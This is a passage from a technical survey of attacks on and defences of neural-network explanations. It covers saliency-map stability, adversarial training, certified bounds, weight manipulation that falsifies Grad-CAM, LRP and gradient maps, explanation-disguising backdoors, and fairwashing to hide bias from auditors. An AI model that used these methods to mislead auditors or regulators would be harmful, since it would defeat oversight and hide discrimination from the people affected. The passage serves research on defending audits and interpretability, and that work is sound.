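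Chang and Lipson's rule is sensible when the input comes from a stranger with something to gain, because that person can choose what the heatmap shows. It is too strict for a hospital that controls its own scanner and wants a rough idea of which parts of an image affect a network's output, since random noise left the broad shape of Ghorbani and colleagues' maps in place. Making stability the test of a good explanation would also be a mistake, because an attacker can still flip the label of a linear classifier even though its gradient map is perfectly stable.

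## From 2018: whether training against attacks makes explanations more reliable

Softplus smoothing makes explanations steadier without changing the network that makes the predictions, but researchers can also train a different network. In 2018, Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez penalized the gradient of the loss with respect to the input during training, so that small changes to a pixel would have little effect on the loss. This protected their networks against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and some other attacks, and made the gradient maps easier to read. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that adversarial training had a similar effect. The gradient maps of their robust networks followed shapes that people consider important, while those of ordinary networks looked mostly like noise.

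Tsipras and colleagues suggested a reason, summarised in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2020). A network that withstands small perturbations must rely on features they leave intact. People ignore such perturbations too, so a robust network should work more like human vision. This fits the account of non-robust features, but most of the early evidence came from people's impressions of the pictures.

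### Sensible, stable and faithful maps

A saliency map is sensible if it highlights what a person would look at, stable if an attacker cannot change it much within a given budget, and faithful if it highlights what the network really used. Papers often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for all three. But any one of them can be missing while the other two hold:

| Explanation | Sensible | Stable | Faithful |
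|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient of a linear classifier whose weights look like noise | No | Yes | Yes |
| An outline of the main object, drawn by edge-detection software that never consults the network | Yes | Yes | No |
| The map of a network that switches from a dog's ears to its nose after a tiny change | Yes | No | Yes |

An explanation method that only detects edges in the image calls for particular caution, because its output would look convincing to a viewer and change little under attack, yet contain no information about the network.

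### Distance and alignment in a linear classifier

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) looked for a mathematical reason why robust networks have clearer saliency maps in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They started with a linear classifier that predicts one of two classes from the sign of the score w·x. The L2 distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, which is also the size of the smallest successful attack. The saliency map is the gradient of the score, which is w.

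They then defined the alignment of an image x with its saliency map ∇f as |x·∇f| / ‖∇f‖. This equals the length of x times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and the map, so among inputs of equal length it is largest when the two point in the same or opposite directions. For the linear classifier, alignment and distance to the boundary have the same formula.

With weights (3, 4), for example, the inputs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5. The first has a score of 25 and lies 25/5 = 5 from the boundary. The second has a score of 15 and lies 15/5 = 3 from it. Their alignments are also 5 and 3.

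However, the saliency map is (3, 4) for both inputs. It is no more faithful for the first input, which only resembles it more. Alignment can therefore help explain why a map looks sensible, since a map that resembles a photograph of a dog will show a dog. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability. On MNIST, for instance, black pixels have the value zero, so the map's values there add nothing to x·∇f.

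### Why the link weakens in real networks

Adding a constant to the score breaks the equality. If the score is w·x − 10, the two inputs lie 3 and 1 from the boundary, but their alignments are still 5 and 3. A ReLU network has many such constants, called biases. Etmann and colleagues proved that the network's score is x·∇f plus a term that depends on the biases. Without biases, a version of the equality holds even for a deep network, if one estimates the distance from the gradient at x.

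That version uses the gradient of the difference between the top two scores, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of the top score alone. Suppose the scores are 10x₁ + x₂ for "dog" and 10x₁ for "cat". The map for "dog" is (10, 1), which makes x₁ look ten times as important as x₂. But x₁ raises both scores equally, so the choice between dog and cat depends only on x₂.

To test how well the link holds in practice, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and seven on ImageNet, using gradient penalties of different strengths. They attacked 1,000 validation images per network to estimate the distances. Median alignment rose steadily with median distance on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off at about the point where the bias terms began to make up much more of the score.

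Across individual images, however, distance and alignment were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. More robust ImageNet networks tend to have better-aligned maps, but a clear map for one photograph is no evidence that the photograph is hard to attack. For the ImageNet network examined, the median of x·∇f was close to zero, so x·∇f was negative about as often as positive. Alignment ignores the sign, so a map resembling the photograph's negative would score the same as one resembling the photograph.

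### Tests on twelve image classifiers

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine attribution methods on 12 ImageNet classifiers. Five classifiers were trained normally, five had the same architectures but were trained adversarially, and two were trained on both normal and attacked images.

Two of their tests checked whether a map highlighted the object inside a box that a person had drawn. Adversarial training improved the results for simple gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP. It made no significant difference for methods that cover up parts of the image, such as LIME, or for CAM and Grad-CAM, a version of CAM that uses gradients to weight the feature maps. Someone who already uses Grad-CAM would therefore gain little on these tests from a robust network and would lose accuracy. Adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's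 accuracy on normal images from 76.15% to 56.25%.

Both tests assume that the network recognises an object from the object's own pixels. If a network identifies boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and fails the tests, because they measure whether a map looks sensible rather than whether it is faithful.

The other two tests are meant to measure faithfulness. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how the class probability falls, and a small area under the resulting curve counts as good. Insertion adds the same pixels to a blank image, and a large area counts as good. Adversarially trained networks did better on deletion with all three groups of methods, while ordinary networks always did better on insertion.

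Differences in confidence can produce this contradiction even when the maps are identical. The ordinary ResNet-50 gave its predictions an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one 0.56. If both probabilities fall in a straight line to zero as pixels are removed, the areas under the lines are 0.445 and 0.28, and the smaller area gives the robust network the better deletion score. If the probabilities rise in a straight line from zero as pixels are added, the larger area gives the ordinary network the better insertion score. Nourelahi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between a network's average confidence and its average deletion score, and they advise against using either test to compare networks that differ in confidence. Their study therefore leaves open whether adversarial training makes maps more faithful.

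### Training for sensible gradients

Noack and colleagues asked the reverse question: does a network become robust if it learns to have sensible gradients? They first trained a robust network and computed its SmoothGrad maps, which average out noise. After removing the weakest values, they used these maps as targets for a new network, whose training minimised

loss − λ₁ cos(g, m) + λ₂‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the correct class's logit and m is the target map. The cosine term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the last term keeps the gradient small. The new network never saw an attacked image during training.

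The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget for the attack:

| Training | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Accuracy under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial, with a small L2 budget | 90.34% | 59.43% | 25.37% |
| Small gradients only | 85.41% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Maps from the robust network | 85.69% | 46.64% | 14.25% |
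| The same maps with their pixels shuffled | 85.70% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 28.00% | 1.84% |

Even shuffled maps gave some protection at 4/255, probably because the training also shrinks the gradient. Unshuffled maps from the robust network helped much more. When Noack and colleagues gradually shuffled the target maps on MNIST, robustness fell even though the gradients became smaller, so the content of the maps must have mattered.

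It is less clear that the maps needed to be sensible. The successful maps all came from a robust network, and the new network may have copied that network's choice of features. Noack and colleagues reply that SmoothGrad maps usually worked better than the robust network's noisier raw gradients. On MNIST with an attack budget of 0.25, the new network was also more accurate than the one that supplied its maps (41.22% against 32.07%). Targets drawn by people would be a better test, because they wouldn't come from a robust network. The method isn't meant as a practical defence, since it needs a robust network to begin with.

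### Robust attribution regularisation

In *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), Jiefeng Chen and colleagues made stability part of the training objective. One version, IG-NORM, minimises

E[ L(x, y) + λ max‖δ‖∞≤ε ‖IG(x, x + δ)‖₁ ].

Here IG is integrated gradients with two changes. The baseline is the original image instead of a black one, and the quantity explained is the loss L. IG computes how much each pixel's change contributed to the change in loss, and these contributions add up to L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y). The norm is the sum of their absolute values.

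Suppose an attack changes two pixels, and one change raises the loss by 0.5 while the other lowers it by 0.5. The total loss stays the same, so adversarial training does not penalize the attack. IG-NORM adds a penalty of 1 because the reasons for the prediction have shifted. Replacing the norm with a plain sum and setting λ to 1 would reduce the objective to the worst-case loss, which is what ordinary adversarial training minimizes.

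The change in loss cannot exceed the norm, so keeping the norm small should also protect the label. But the defender can only approximate the maximum with a search, as in adversarial training.

### Certified bounds on explanations

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, replaced the search with a proof. They represent all permitted versions of an input as a box, with lower and upper limits for each feature. They pass these limits through the network, then back through the gradient calculation, to get lower and upper bounds on every entry of the gradient. This takes about as much computation as four ordinary predictions.

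The network that computes the larger of two inputs, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how this works. Suppose an attack can change each input by up to 0.02. At (0.90, 0.10), the difference x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.76 and 0.84, so the ReLU is always on, the gradient is always (1, 0), and no attack within the budget can change the map. At (0.51, 0.50), the difference ranges from −0.03 to 0.05, so the ReLU may be on or off, and the method can only bound each gradient entry between 0 and 1.

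These bounds allow the gradient (1, 1), which the function never has. The bounds are safe but can be loose, so a failure to certify an explanation doesn't prove that an attack exists. For example, Wicker and colleagues could not certify an ordinary network's explanations on a dataset of chest X-rays, even though the network resisted the attacks they tried.

To rule out a targeted attack, the method finds the map within the bounds that is closest to the attacker's target. If that map is still too different from the target, no attack within the budget can succeed. The method also adds the total width of the bounds to the training loss, which pushes the network towards behaving linearly inside each box of permitted inputs. If the network becomes exactly linear there, its gradient correctly describes the effect of every permitted change. The map is then both stable and faithful, although it may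 still make no sense to a person.

Stronger guarantees reduced accuracy on images. On MNIST, each increase of 0.01 in the training budget lowered accuracy by about 2%. Training with a budget of 0.01 lowered it by 5% on small images of skin conditions and by 3% on the chest X-rays. Wicker and colleagues found no loss on Adult or German Credit, where they simulated an attacker who tries to push gender into the five most important features. Only their training method produced certificates. On Adult, explanations remained vulnerable to the attack when the network was trained with a form of gradient penalty, a method related to the one that gave Ross and Doshi-Velez cleaner maps.

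The same calculation covers small changes to a network's weights. In the medical tests, it could rule out attacks that changed each weight by up to 2.5%, but a model's owner can change them by more.

### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, point out that a network can have stable maps and still rely on irrelevant features. Their method, EGAT, tries to control the map's content as well as its stability. It adds three terms to the usual classification loss:

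- The attack term uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter each training image, then penalises changes in the predicted probabilities and in the Grad-CAM map.
- The guidance term penalises differences between the Grad-CAM map and a guide map of where the network ought to look.
- The blending term mixes two images of the same class and asks for the correct label and a matching mixture of their maps.

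Human-drawn guides are expensive, so EGAT uses a greyscale copy of the image. Chen and colleagues argue that greyscale brings out the boundaries of objects. But the loss pushes importance towards the bright parts of the guide, so for a black dog on snow it would favour the snow. EGAT therefore resembles the edge-detection case, because the target comes from the image alone and would be the same for any network.

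Chen and colleagues tested EGAT on VLCS, which has about 25,000 photographs from four datasets, and Terra Incognita, which has about 11,000 wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. The table shows accuracy under ten steps of PGD with a budget of 0.02, or about 5 grey levels.

| Data | Ordinary training | IG-NORM | EGAT | EGAT without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51% | 76.54% | 98.23% | 97.34% |
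| LabelMe | 4.24% | 1.88% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 6.66% | 52.19% | 55.23% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 11.29% | 45.18% | 47.59% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 36.03% | 54.52% | 54.33% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 13.07% | 48.34% | 49.60% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 3.50% | 42.40% | 42.82% |
| Location 100 | 12.13% | 8.44% | 55.27% | 62.40% |

Models trained with EGAT are far more robust than ordinarily trained ones and lose little accuracy on normal images. But the guidance contributes almost nothing to this. Training without the guidance gave higher accuracy under attack on five of the eight datasets and the same accuracy on one.

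Guidance didn't clearly improve the explanations either. Chen and colleagues measured comprehensiveness, the drop in class probability after removing the highlighted area, and sufficiency, the drop when only that area remains. A faithful map should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. Adding guidance improved comprehensiveness on four of the eight datasets and worsened sufficiency on six. Compared with ordinary training, the full method was better on comprehensiveness in seven cases and worse on sufficiency in seven. Both measures depend on the network's confidence, so they may have the same weakness as deletion and insertion.

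Better guides might help more. With human-labelled guides, a network trained on Caltech101 classified 56.80% of VOC2007 images correctly, up from 46.59% with greyscale guides. These images had not been attacked, so the result measures accuracy on unfamiliar photographs, not adversarial robustness.

Chen and colleagues report a 37% improvement in accuracy under attack, with 16% more training time per epoch. The 16% is probably not relative to ordinary training, since several steps of PGD multiply the time each batch takes.

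EGAT was tested against four kinds of attack, all aimed at the label. None was designed to change the heatmap while keeping the label, or to change the label while keeping the heatmap, although both kinds of attack had been known for years. EGAT's training also uses PGD only to find images that damage the prediction, and checks the heatmap on those images, so it never searches for the perturbation that would change the heatmap most. The visual evidence for stable heatmaps is three example photographs. How well EGAT would withstand an attacker who knows about its Grad-CAM term is therefore unknown.

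### Attribution-aware refinement

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use LIME to decide which pixels a network should stop relying on. They train a ResNet-18 normally and flag a feature as "spurious" if LIME gives it a high score that a separate ResNet-50 doesn't support, if the network's output is very sensitive to it, or if its LIME score varies widely when the input changes slightly. They set the flagged features to zero, penalise the network's gradient there, and train on images attacked with FGSM. Then they recompute the LIME scores and repeat.

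On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels, accuracy under PGD rose from 44.06% to 71.41%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 23.06% to 41.96%. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03, accuracy under FGSM rose from 21.95% to 50.05%. For comparison, the larger network that Mądry and colleagues trained without explanations in 2017 scored 56.1% against FGSM at a slightly larger budget.

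Wang and colleagues don't compare their method with adversarial training alone, so the improvement could come entirely from the attacked images. Their results on images with added noise, blur or bad weather are hard to interpret. Average accuracy under PGD at 0.01 was 84.81% on these damaged images and 71.41% on clean ones, although damage should make classification harder. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

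The results for foggy images suggest that the network's resistance was partly specific to FGSM. As the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.03, accuracy under FGSM stayed near 57%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 34.31% to 2.01%. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar failure in networks trained with FGSM at large budgets.

The paper's mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The calculation of how large an attack must be sets the gradients of all flagged features to zero, but training only makes those gradients small, and an attacker can still change those pixels. If 1,000 flagged features each have a gradient of 0.01, an L∞ attack can use a combined gradient of 10 that the guarantee leaves out.

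Wang and colleagues give no training times, but LIME is slow. Nourelahi and colleagues measured a median of 7.2 seconds per ImageNet photograph. At that speed, one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 100 hours, though smaller images and a smaller network should reduce this considerably.

The paper reports no measurements of explanation quality, and its only attacks are FGSM and PGD aimed at the label. An attacker who knew the method could concentrate on pixels that the three conditions do not flag, or include the LIME scores in the attack's objective, but Wang and colleagues tested neither approach.

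## From 2019: models altered so that their explanations mislead

The defences described so far protect an honest owner from a stranger who tampers with an input. In 2019 researchers began to study cases where the owner is the adversary and tries to mislead a regulator, an auditor or a customer. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income predictor relies on race, and who alters the model to hide this instead of fixing it. The regulator can check accuracy on fresh data but depends on explanations to check for bias.

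A model's owner has far more freedom to mislead than an outsider. One change to the weights alters the explanation of every input, including inputs the owner has never seen, and no perturbation budget limits the change. Certified explanations help little, because the certificates cover only small changes to an input or to the weights, and an owner can make larger changes to the weights. The main constraint is that the altered model must still predict about as well as the original.

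### Keeping the predictions and moving the explanations

The owner takes a trained model and continues training it with a loss of the form

K(w) + λ·M(w),

where w is the list of weights. K is small while the model predicts well, M is small when the explanations look the way the owner wants, and λ sets how much predictive quality the owner will give up.

Heo and colleagues used the ordinary classification loss for K, which only keeps the new model about as accurate as the old one. A stricter loss would penalise any difference between the two models' outputs. The choice matters to the people affected because two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people.

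The owner also avoids an obstacle that input attacks face. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, changing the pixels doesn't change the gradient map, which is why Ghorbani and colleagues had to replace ReLU with softplus. The owner can change the map by changing the weights, because the map depends directly on them. This works even on a linear classifier, whose map no input attack can change.

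### Heatmaps on ImageNet networks

Heo and colleagues altered three ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, with four different goals for M:

- The location version makes the heatmap highlight the frame of the image, whatever the image contains. M is the average squared difference between the heatmap and a fixed mask, with 1 on the frame and 0 elsewhere.
- The top-k and centre-of-mass versions have the same aims as Ghorbani and colleagues' input attacks of those names.
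- The swap version exchanges the explanations for "African elephant" and "fire truck" in composite images that contain both.

The original networks classified 72.4%, 76.1% and 74.4% of the validation images correctly. The 24 altered versions lost 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points of accuracy, 1.6 on average. A regulator who had never seen the original network would have no reason to find the altered version's accuracy suspicious.

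The table shows how often the location version succeeded on 10,000 validation images, judged by a threshold that Heo and colleagues set. Each row is a network altered to fool one method, and the last three columns show which methods it fooled.

| Network | Method the owner targeted | Grad-CAM | LRP | Simple gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8% | 87.5% | 66.8% |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
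| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1% | 83.2% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7% | 26.6% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8% | 0.4% | 92.1% |

Altering a model to fool layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) often fooled simple gradients too. Heo and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that LRP, simple gradients and Grad-CAM all use gradients in some form. Altering a model to fool Grad-CAM had almost no effect on LRP, so an auditor who compared the two would see them disagree. But explanations of unaltered models often disagree as well, and a model's owner could include several methods in M.

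The swap worked only on some networks. When aimed at LRP on VGG19, it succeeded for about 95% of the 200 test composites. On DenseNet121, it never succeeded for more than 4%.

A changed heatmap is misleading only if the network still uses much the same pixels as before. To test this, Heo and colleagues removed parts of each image in order of importance and tracked the score of a DenseNet121 altered with the top-k version. When they used the original network's heatmap to set the order, the altered network's score fell almost exactly as the original's had, so it still relied on much the same areas. When they used the altered network's heatmap, the score fell less than when they removed parts at random.

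Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator cannot detect the hidden bias without the original model or the training data, but their removal test suggests a possible check. An auditor with only the altered network can compare removal in the heatmap's order with removal in a random order, and a heatmap that does worse than random is a clear warning. Because both tests use the same network, they avoid the differences in confidence that distort deletion scores between networks. An owner who expected this check could still try to produce a misleading heatmap that does better than random.

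Other checks worked less well. Adding small random changes to the weights of an altered ResNet50 did not expose or undo the manipulation. Adversarial training didn't prevent it either. Heo and colleagues altered an adversarially trained ResNet50 so that Grad-CAM highlighted the frame, and the network kept its accuracy on normal images and under projected gradient descent attacks. Accuracy under attack is therefore not evidence that the owner has left the explanations unaltered. SmoothGrad was harder to manipulate. Producing a convincing false map on VGG19 reduced top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, by about 10%.

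### Hiding a protected attribute

Heo and colleagues also gave a brief example on Adult, in which they removed race and sex from the explanation of an income classifier at almost no cost in accuracy. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, studied this use in detail. They retrained networks on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset with the loss

L + (α/n) Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|,

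where L is the classification loss, j is the protected attribute and the sum runs over the n people in the training data. The second term penalises the network whenever a small change in the protected attribute would change the loss. They set α to 3 and trained for 100 more steps.

The penalty concerns only a simple gradient, but it lowered the attribute's rank in all six explanation methods they tried. On Adult, LIME originally placed sex among the five most important features for 4,029 people, and SHAP did so for 3,821. After the change, the figures were 29 people for LIME and almost nobody for SHAP. These are averages over ten networks. The SHAP results are less surprising than they look, because the version used is an approximation that relies on gradients. LIME works from the model's outputs alone, so it is the better evidence that the attack transfers. (Other attacks on LIME and SHAP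 exploit the altered copies that these methods submit to a model.)

Average accuracy on test data fell by 2 to 3 percentage points on three datasets and by 4 to 6 on German Credit. The share of predictions that changed was much larger: about 10% on Adult, 7% on the bank data, 16% to 18% on German Credit and 18% to 19% on COMPAS. When Dimanov and colleagues hid age on COMPAS, accuracy fell by 3.2 points and 19.0% of the predictions changed. Because there are only two possible outcomes, about 11 defendants in every 100 must have gone from a correct prediction to a wrong one, and about 8 from a wrong one to a correct one. An auditor would notice these changes immediately, but only with the old predictions to compare against.

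Lowering the attribute's apparent importance did not reliably make the models fairer. Dimanov and colleagues measured six kinds of unfairness, including the demographic parity gap, before and after the change. Some models became less fair, some became fairer and others barely changed, with no consistent pattern. In a workshop version of the paper, they report that networks with at most five hidden layers consistently became less fair, but the chart's caption describes no consistent pattern. The two versions also disagree on whether demographic parity rose or fell in their example. The safest conclusion is that the drop in importance gave no information about fairness.

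Dimanov and colleagues use an example of five imaginary people to show that a model can be unfair without using the protected attribute. The model uses one feature other than age. It rejects the only young person, who deserved approval. Of the four older people, it approves the two who deserved it and rejects the two who did not. The approval rate among deserving people is therefore 0% for the young and 100% for the old. An attribution of zero for age is accurate here, and the model has not been manipulated.

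There is some evidence that the altered networks still used the attribute. They were more accurate than networks trained with the attribute held constant, and their average predictions still varied with it. A network can use an attribute but have almost no slope at either of its two values if the score jumps steeply between them. Suppose the data codes sex as x = 0 or 1 and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))). The score is almost 0 at x = 0 and almost 1 at x = 1, so sex decides the outcome, yet the slope at both points is only about 0.0009.

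A jump like this can make the simple gradient misleading, but it should not have that effect on every method. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 would attribute the whole jump to sex for anyone coded 1, yet sex fell in that method's ranking too. The networks may therefore also have shifted some of their reliance to related columns, such as marital status, a possibility that Dimanov and colleagues raise.

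### Different gradients, identical decisions

These altered networks all lost some accuracy or changed some predictions. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* that, in principle, an owner can make a network's explanations mislead without either effect.

Suppose two features are always equal in the data. One model outputs the first feature and another outputs the second. They agree on every real input, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The function a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ also agrees with them for any a, and its gradient is (a, 1 − a), which is (1,000, −999) when a = 1,000. The data fixes only the sum of the two entries, which is the rate at which the output changes when both features rise together, so the model's owner can choose how to divide that sum between them.

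Anders and colleagues apply the same idea to a simulated bank. Its model scores applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with men coded 1 and women −1, so the gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds a column for tax paid, which is always 0.4 × income. For every applicant, 0.4 × income − tax equals zero, so the bank can add any multiple of this expression to the score without changing a single decision. If it adds 1,000 times the expression, the weights become:

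| Model | Gender | Income | Tax | Gender's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| Altered | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 | 0.06% |

The weight on gender is unchanged, but it no longer shows up in a chart of relative importance. Many real tables contain columns calculated from other columns, so a bank could easily find an opportunity like this.

An auditor who is allowed to submit invented applicants can detect that this model was altered. Raising the tax entry by 0.01 while leaving income unchanged lowers the score by 10, enough to turn almost any approval into a refusal. In a neural network, a strange response to impossible inputs is weaker evidence of tampering, because ordinary training also leaves the network's behaviour on such inputs largely to chance.

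The theorem extends the argument to curved data manifolds. For any classifier with bounded gradients and any explanation its owner wants to show, there is another classifier that gives the same output at every point on the data manifold and has an explanation close to the desired one. If the manifold has d dimensions, the input has D features and every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference between its explanation and the desired one is at most d/D. Anders and colleagues prove this for simple gradients, for gradients multiplied by the input and for one form of LRP.

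The proof works because agreement on the data fixes the gradient in only d directions, and the owner can choose it in the other D − d. For an MNIST image, D is 784. Anders and colleagues later approximate the manifold around such an image with 30 dimensions, which would make the bound about 0.04. In the bank example, d is 2 and D is 3, so the bound is 0.67 and guarantees almost nothing. The theorem is therefore much more worrying for images than for a short table without redundant columns. It proves that the second classifier exists, but not that an owner can find it.

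Anders and colleagues trained networks to keep the original outputs while showing the number 42 as the explanation of every image. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The false explanations had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical, even on test images. A single altered network produced false explanations with simple gradients, gradients multiplied by the input and integrated gradients. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10.

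### Projecting the explanation onto the data

Anders and colleagues also propose a defence, which keeps only the part of the gradient that the data determines. In the example of two equal features, real inputs can vary only along the direction (1, 1). Projecting a gradient onto that direction replaces both entries with their average, so (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1,000, −999) all become (0.5, 0.5). In the bank example, both models have the projected gradient (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender's share returns to 88%.

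For images, nobody knows the manifold exactly, so the auditor has to estimate its directions around each input. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat 30-dimensional surface through each input's nearest training images. This failed on CIFAR-10, where an image's nearest neighbours look quite different from it. For that dataset, they trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, and used the directions in which the reconstruction can vary. The procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe it as computationally demanding and challenging for datasets like ImageNet.

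Projection removed most of the false 42s. Anders and colleagues then trained networks to falsify the projected explanations directly, but these attacks were considerably less successful, even with more than twice the weight on the false explanation. An owner who supplied the data for estimating the manifold might be able to influence the projection itself, but Anders and colleagues didn't test that.

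Projection also hides which of two matching features a model uses, which matters for fairness. Suppose the first of the two equal features is the applicant's sex and the second is a title, "Mr" or "Ms", that always matches it. The projected explanation is (0.5, 0.5) whether the model uses sex, the title or both, so an auditor cannot tell from it whether the owner broke a rule against using the sex column. If the model uses only the title, the explanation still gives half the credit to sex.

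This makes no difference to the people in the data, since both models treat each of them identically and have the same demographic parity gap. It matters once the two features no longer match, for instance if the lender begins to accept applications without titles. To find out which column the model uses, an auditor has to inspect the model itself or submit applications in which the two columns do not match, which are the unrealistic inputs that projection is designed to disregard.

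Most substitutes for a protected attribute are imperfect. If the title matches sex for 99% of applicants, the other 1% show which column the model uses, but an estimate of the manifold that treats them as noise will discard that evidence.

### Backdoors that switch the explanation

The models above give misleading explanations all the time, so an auditor could find the problem on almost any test input. A backdoor lets the owner confine it to inputs that contain a trigger. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, first changed a network's weights and architecture so that Grad-CAM produced any heatmap they wanted, with accuracy essentially unchanged. They then built a network whose Grad-CAM explanation is correct unless a specific pattern appears in the input. (Baniecki and Biecek describe the reverse arrangement, in which the pattern restores the original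 explanation.)

Explanations had been one way to catch backdoors that change a network's prediction. If a network has learned to label an image "automobile" whenever it contains a small patch, the heatmap tends to highlight the patch. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) presents two attacks that remove this clue. In the red-herring attack, the trigger changes the label and moves the heatmap to irrelevant features. In the full-disguise attack, the trigger changes the label but leaves the heatmap as it would be without the trigger. The analyst then sees a wrong label with an explanation that looks normal for that image, much as in the ADV² attack, but the attacker doesn't need to run a separate search for each image.

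The attacker trains the network with a variant of the K + λM loss on a mix of ordinary images and images that contain the trigger. The network must keep its usual labels and explanations on the ordinary images and produce the attacker's choices on those with the trigger. This suits an attacker who supplies trained networks to others, because the network behaves well in every test the customer is likely to run.

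Checks on ordinary inputs therefore can't rule out a backdoor, and searching for the trigger is slow. Even if an auditor knew that the trigger was a 5-by-5 square of black or white pixels somewhere in a CIFAR-10 image, they would have about 26 billion combinations of pattern and position to search. A backdoor may also respond to patterns that resemble its trigger, which would make the search easier, but triggers can use colours and other shapes, which would make it harder.

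*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes a defence that uses the network's batch normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values passing through the network with a mean and a variance stored during training, then apply a learned scale and shift. Fine-tuning on images with triggers may leave traces in these numbers. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to keep the numbers unchanged, and networks without such layers would need a different defence.

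Noppel's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (2026), extends backdoors of this kind to Android malware detection. It also describes a composite attack, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that a trigger changes the prediction, then adds a separate small perturbation to each input to falsify its explanation. Because the network is not trained to give false explanations, inspecting its weights could at best reveal the ordinary backdoor. Noppel also proposes a form of adversarial training that covers explanations, but to defend against altered inputs rather than altered models.

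## From 2019: hiding bias from fairness audits

Retraining a network until its explanations mislead takes skill, and it usually changes some predictions. A company facing a fairness audit often has easier options, because auditors seldom see the model itself. They work from what the company gives them:

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor does with it | How the company can mislead |
|---|---|---|
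| A simpler model that supposedly describes the real one | Reads its rules and measures its fairness | Picks a fair-looking imitation out of many close ones |
| Answers to queries | Computes LIME or SHAP scores | Answers differently when a query does not look like a real person |
| A sample of past decisions | Compares approval rates between groups | Picks a sample in which the difference is small |

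### Substitute models

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) defined the term as promoting the false perception that a company's models are fair. In their main scenario, a group of rejected people demands to know how an unfair model reached its decisions. The company answers with a rule list, a short series of if-then rules, and claims that the model works this way. The list's fidelity is the share of the model's decisions about the group that it reproduces.

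A substitute can have high fidelity and still hide a large gap. The bank assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups and approves 56 in group A and 38 in group B. A substitute that approves 18 more people in group B and copies every other decision has a demographic parity gap of zero, yet it agrees with the real model on 182 of 200 applicants, a fidelity of 91%. Hiding the gap reduces fidelity even less when the disadvantaged group is small. If group B made up a tenth of all applicants, changing 18% of its decisions would leave a fidelity of 98.2%.

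The company still has to find readable rules that do this. Aïvodji and colleagues' algorithm, LaundryML, searches for lists that minimise

(1 − β)·m + β·u + λK,

where m is the share of decisions the list gets wrong, u is its demographic parity gap and K is the number of rules. A larger β favours fairness over fidelity. The search produces 50 lists for each setting, and the company can choose the most convenient. It needs only the model's decisions.

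The researchers tried this on random forests, models that combine the votes of many decision trees. On Adult, the gap between men and women was 0.13 for the forest and 0.058 for the chosen rule list, which had a fidelity of 90.8%. On COMPAS, the gap between racial groups fell from 0.17 to 0.080, with a fidelity of 74.8%. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most influential feature in the Adult forest and the least influential in the rule list.

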